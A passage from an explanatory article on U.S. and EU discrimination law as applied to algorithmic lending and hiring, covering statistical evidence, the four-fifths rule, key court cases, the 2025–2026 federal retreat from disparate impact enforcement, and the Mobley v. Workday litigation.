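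When a model shows a disparity, most of the lenders described in the interviews look for an alternative by removing one input at a time and retraining. This would immediately find the lottery at the invented employer. It is less likely to work when several inputs carry the same information about race, because removing one leaves the others in place. A few participants described much broader searches, which involved comparing thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

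How much performance loss to accept was a constant source of conflict. One participant called it "the source of half of my misery in life". Some modelling teams rejected alternatives that were only trivially less accurate, even though their companies might let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it for other reasons. In the end, business executives could decide to keep the original model and accept the legal risk.

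Many lenders also withhold data on race and sex from the people who build their models. This makes it harder to argue that the modellers chose an input because of race, but it also makes disparities harder to fix. One engineer described teams that were told to change a model but not allowed to see the analysis that had found the problem. Another lender gave its modellers a tool that reported disparities without revealing anyone's race, but limited how often they could use it because they might work out the demographic data from repeated runs.

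## What courts and regulators accept as proof

Statistics seldom prove a discrimination claim by themselves, and a result that helps one type of claim may add little to another. In a disparate treatment case, statistics are circumstantial evidence of why someone made a decision. In a disparate impact case, they can establish the disparity that the employer or lender then has to justify.

| Result | Disparate treatment claim | Disparate impact claim |
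|---|---|---|
| Gap in a paired test | Strong evidence that the decision maker reacts to the trait | Little help, because both testers present the same qualifications |
| Gap after controlling for everything the decision maker used | Evidence of intent | Can miss the effect of the challenged practice |
| Gap that appears when the challenged factor is left out | Weak evidence of intent | Evidence of a disparity and its cause |
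| Gap between people with the same estimated risk | Weak evidence of intent | Evidence that risk does not justify the disparity |
| Lower hit rate, or better results among the people hired | Could reflect dislike, a mistaken belief or a badly chosen factor | Evidence against the claimed justification |

### Using numbers to prove intent

Testers can sometimes bring a case themselves. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), an agent falsely told a Black tester that no apartments were available. The U.S. Supreme Court let her sue under the Fair Housing Act even though she had never meant to rent one. The white tester, who was told the truth, could not sue on that basis.

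Most plaintiffs have only the employer's records. A regression on those records shows how the employer treated a group on average, but not why it rejected a particular person. Courts give the average more weight when the plaintiff claims that discrimination was the employer's standard practice. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), eight of a trucking company's 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black, and the company had hired all eight after the litigation began. The government added testimony about more than 40 specific incidents. Once the government had proved a general practice, the company had to show that it had lawful reasons for turning down individual applicants.

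The Court refused to draw that kind of inference in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). A Georgia jury had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study in which David Baldus and two colleagues examined more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases. After adjusting for 39 non-racial factors, they found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was Black.

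The majority assumed the study was sound and still ruled against McCleskey, five to four. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that McCleskey had to prove that the people who decided his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. Each jury is different and weighs many factors, and the state cannot call jurors to explain their verdict. Powell also thought that criminal justice depends on discretion, so the Court would need exceptionally clear proof before inferring that someone had abused it.

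The point about juries does distinguish capital sentencing from employment, where one company makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. It is less convincing for prosecutors, since a single office decides many times whether to seek the death penalty. *McCleskey* therefore limits what a statewide pattern can prove in a constitutional challenge to one defendant's sentence, but it does not establish that regressions are poor evidence of discrimination.

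### When the parties dispute the controls

A year earlier, the Court had accepted a regression that omitted some variables. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the government compared the pay of Black and white employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service, which had been segregated until 1965. Among people with the same job title, education and length of service, Black employees earned $331 a year less in 1974 and $395 less in 1975. The Court of Appeals had rejected the figures because they left out other influences on pay, such as differences between counties.

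The Supreme Court reversed. A missing variable normally affects how persuasive a regression is, not whether a court may consider it, although some regressions are too incomplete to be relevant. The plaintiffs had to show that discrimination was more likely than not, but did not have to measure everything that might affect pay. The Court also noted that the employer had listed other factors without trying to show that they removed the gap. The trial court in the Sears case had not required the employer to show this.

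The choice of comparison population can matter more than any control variable. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a suburban district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers over two years, of whom 15 (3.7%) were Black. Black people made up 15.4% of teachers in the area with the city included and 5.7% without it.

| Comparison population | Black teachers expected among 405 hired | Shortfall in standard deviations |
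|---|---|---|
| County and city | 62 | More than 6 |
| County without the city | 23 | Less than 2 |

The first comparison nearly rules out chance, but the second does not. The district argued that the city drew Black teachers away from the suburbs by trying to keep its own teaching staff half Black. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which population was the right one for the comparison.

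In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz* (1989), women on the faculty claimed that the university underpaid them. They argued that a regression of pay should not control for academic rank because the university might have discriminated in awarding ranks. Controlling for rank weakened the evidence of a pay gap. The courts accepted the control because the women had not shown that discrimination affected ranks at New Paltz, and this did much to decide the case against them.

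This is Ayres's included-variable problem in a treatment case. The ruling sensibly makes the answer depend on evidence about the particular employer, but it also means a plaintiff who wants to drop a control as suspect should be ready to prove that it is.

### A practice, a cause and a large enough gap

In an impact case, the plaintiff has to connect the disparity to something the defendant does. Clara Watson, a Black bank teller, applied for four promotions, and each time her supervisors used their own judgement and chose a white candidate. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can challenge such discretion as a practice with a disparate impact. Four justices added that the plaintiff must identify the specific practice and show a disparity large enough to suggest that the practice caused it. When Congress amended Title VII in 1991, it kept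 the requirement to identify a specific practice, but it allowed plaintiffs to challenge a decision process as a whole if its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

The Court applied a similar requirement to housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the case in which Ayres filed his brief. The agency awarded tax credits to developers of low-income housing. From 1999 to 2008, it approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed non-elderly units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, but for only 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were. The Inclusive Communities Project argued that this kept Black tenants out of white suburbs.

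The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion also required "robust causality", so a plaintiff must identify the policy that produced the disparity. In 2016, the trial court ruled against the group that brought the case because it had not identified a specific policy behind the disparity.

Plaintiffs suing the invented employer would have less trouble because they could name the diploma rule, which accounts for the whole 15-point gap in hiring. They would then have to show that the gap is large enough.

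### Where the four-fifths rule goes wrong

An impact ratio of 80% has never been the legal limit, as Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, although many people who build or audit software treat it as one. Four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, to help them choose which employers to scrutinise. Courts have found disparate impact at ratios above 80% and declined to find it at ratios below 80%.

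The main defect is that the ratio ignores the number of people involved. Courts therefore also use significance tests, which measure how easily chance could have produced the gap. A common version is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the rate for both groups together. The result is the gap in standard deviations. If the practice had no effect, a gap of two or more would occur about one time in 20, and courts often look for two or three.

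Most of the selection rates below come from Raghavan and Kim's examples. The last row is the invented employer.

| Selected from each group | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 and 73 of 100 | 81% | Passes | 3.1 |
| 3 of 10 and 2 of 10 | 67% | Fails | 0.5 |
| 30 of 100 and 20 of 100 | 67% | Fails | 1.6 |
| 20 of 1,000 and 15 of 1,000 | 75% | Fails | 0.9 |
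| 300 of 1,000 and 150 of 1,000 | 50% | Fails | 8.0 |

In the first row, the employer passes even though members of the second group are 2.7 times as likely to be rejected and chance is an unlikely explanation. In the second, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would make men the disadvantaged group. The fourth row shows that a very selective employer can fail because of a difference of half a percentage point.

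In large samples, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.5% are more than two standard deviations apart, but few people would think that gap justifies a lawsuit. It is better to consider both the size of the gap and its significance, as Raghavan and Kim say courts do in practice, than to rely on either alone.

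Software adds other difficulties. If a hiring program scores every applicant, the employer can choose a cut-off at which the groups' selection rates match, even if the ranking favours one group and a recruiter later works from that ranking. A program that searches a database for the ten best candidates has no obvious pool of applicants, so the company can pick the denominator that gives the best ratio of selection rates. A model that passes with applicants in New York may fail with applicants in Atlanta. A developer can also improve the ratio without changing the model by adding well-qualified members of a disadvantaged group to the test data.

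These comparisons of selection rates do not use data on outcomes, so they do not measure whether the employer chose well, and an employer that hired by lottery would pass them. Ignoring outcomes is an advantage when the outcome data are biased, as the cost data were for the hospital program.

### Throwing out a test because of its results

An employer that sees a low impact ratio may want to change the practice that produced it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about New Haven's exams for promoting firefighters to lieutenant and captain, the Supreme Court held that making such a change can itself be disparate treatment.

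| Passed the exam | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

Because the city promoted from the top scorers, no Black candidate could have filled any of the posts then vacant. The city discarded the exam results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, then sued.

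They won by five votes to four. The majority held that the city acted because of race when it rejected the exam results based on who had passed. An employer may do that only if it has a strong basis in evidence to believe it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court agreed that the impact ratios, which were well below 80%, were enough to start a disparate impact case. But the ratios alone did not show that the city would lose, and it had little evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally good alternative.

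The statistical evidence was also less conclusive than the ratios suggest. By the formula above, the gap between Black and white candidates was 1.3 standard deviations on the captain's exam and 1.9 on the lieutenant's.

Justice Kennedy's opinion lets employers consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. The timing matters because New Haven's candidates had already studied for the exams and had come to rely on the results. A company that compares several models before using any of them, and picks an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity, is therefore in a stronger legal position than New Haven was. It still faces some legal risk because it considers race when choosing. Raghavan and Kim report that developers avoid using protected traits as inputs to correct a model because they fear this would count as discrimination.

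Justice Antonin Scalia went further in a separate opinion. He wrote that the impact provisions put a "racial thumb on the scales" and that the Court would sooner or later have to decide whether they are constitutional. The federal government now makes much the same argument.

### What federal agencies have stopped enforcing

The changes of 2025 and 2026 have come from the president and the agencies, which issue regulations and choose which cases to bring, rather than from Congress or the courts. Executive Order 14281, which President Donald Trump signed in April 2025, makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and tells agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The effect varies by field because the underlying law is different in each.

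**Employment.** The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reviewed the EEOC's guidelines at the request of the commission's chair. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026), the office concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent. It interprets Title VII as forbidding only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It also presumes that aptitude tests are related to the job, and accepts any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose.

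That reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the Court struck down aptitude tests without finding a discriminatory purpose, or with the 1991 amendment, which requires the employer to demonstrate business necessity. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the opinion neither amends Title VII nor binds courts. The EEOC has nonetheless decided to stop investigating impact claims, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The agency also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Another law firm, Ogletree Deakins, warns that employers would then lose the protection they get from validating their tests under the guidelines, but could still face impact suits from private plaintiffs and state agencies.

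**Credit.** The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no explicit provision on disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate impact claims. Lenders' liability for disparate impact rested heavily on Regulation B, which had recognised an "effects test" since 1977. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. The ban on disparate treatment remains.

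Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in May (WRE News, *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB Over Changes*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on October 29. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which helps to represent them, sets out their case. The second suit's plaintiffs also object to new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and to a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying.

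The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces the credit law, voted 2–0 in August 2026 to give up all disparate impact claims. It says it never had authority to bring them. It will still bring disparate treatment claims against lenders. The FTC also eased obligations from past cases against two car dealers, Napleton and Passport, and a person formerly associated with a third.

In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to repeal its disparate impact regulations and leave the standard to the courts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). HUD had already told its staff in September 2025 to prioritise intentional discrimination. Repeal would not undo *Inclusive Communities*, so tenants and borrowers could still sue over disparate impact. Consumer Finance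 Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that mortgage lenders therefore still face these claims under the housing law, even though the CFPB no longer recognises them under the credit law.

**Federally funded programmes.** In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact regulations for organisations it funds, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. This may matter more than the other changes, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot sue to enforce such regulations, so they cannot take over cases that the department drops.

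State law is unaffected. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that keep strict rules for lenders. A company that operates nationally still has reason to test for disparate impact, regardless of what federal agencies enforce.

### The arguments over the retreat

*Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* makes the fullest case for the new policy. It argues that almost every policy affects groups differently, so agencies can pick almost any target. It also says that the business-necessity defence is too uncertain to reassure companies, so they protect themselves by racially balancing their results. The law would then push them into the discrimination it forbids. The statement considers disparate-treatment claims sufficient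 because judges have long experience of spotting neutral excuses for intentional discrimination.

The FTC also objects to the statistics, citing criticism that estimating race from surnames and addresses produces high error rates for minorities. It lists the four-fifths rule and Fisher's exact test, a significance test suited to small samples, as suspect. The criticism of the four-fifths rule is fair, but Fisher's test is a sound way to check whether chance could explain a gap. It cannot show whether the gap is justified, which the later steps of an impact case address.

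Opponents reply first that the agencies are overriding Congress. Representative Bobby Scott (2026) made this point in a January letter to the EEOC's chair, recalling that Congress explicitly prohibited disparate impact when it amended Title VII in 1991. The argument is strong for employment but weaker for credit, where the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* relies instead on 50 years of consistent practice by Congress, courts and regulators.

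The other reply is that disparate treatment claims miss some discrimination. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that may have biases built in. A search for pretext would probably have found nothing in the case of the health program that predicted cost.

Fear of liability may well lead some companies to aim for balanced numbers, and a rigid four-fifths rule would encourage this. But an employer can also avoid liability by showing that its test predicts performance, or by dropping a requirement that serves no purpose. The hypothetical employer could replace its diploma rule with a lottery, without considering anyone's race. The objection is strongest where a practice has real value but collecting the evidence to defend it would cost more than balancing the numbers.

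### Mobley v. Workday

A closely watched American case over hiring software is going ahead without help from federal agencies. Derek Mobley says that companies using screening tools from Workday, a maker of personnel software, rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He and other applicants allege discrimination based on race, age, sex and disability. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people can choose to join.

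In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts in other regions have held the opposite. In June, she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July, she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

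Workday is now trying to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of November 10, which Lin will hear on March 9, 2027. The filings closely follow the requirements of *Watson*. On the specific practice, Workday says the applicants challenge three features, which two companies built on different data and which each employer switches on and configures for itself. On causation, it says that employers make the decisions, and that for most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

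Workday adds that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is limited evidence because most job applications end that way, with or without a biased tool. A useful comparison would show whether older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, at the employers that had enabled the features than at those that had not. The applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over do not include it.

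Better evidence may exist, but the applicants cannot see it. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records a ruling, reported on June 1, that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. Workday also told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. If true, that is a good defense against a claim of disparate treatment but not against one of disparate impact.

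### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law makes a similar distinction but defines the two categories differently. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of racial or ethnic origin than another person in a comparable situation, and the claimant need not prove a hostile motive. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A claimant can succeed without statistics because the test is whether the rule would cause such a disadvantage. For both kinds, once the facts suggest discrimination, the defendant has to disprove it. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), an electricity company had placed its meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district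 but at a normal height elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice told the Bulgarian court to treat this as direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnic origin, and otherwise to ask whether the practice was justified. Accurate prediction is not a general defence. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the same court struck down an exception that had let insurers use actuarial data to charge men and women different premiums.
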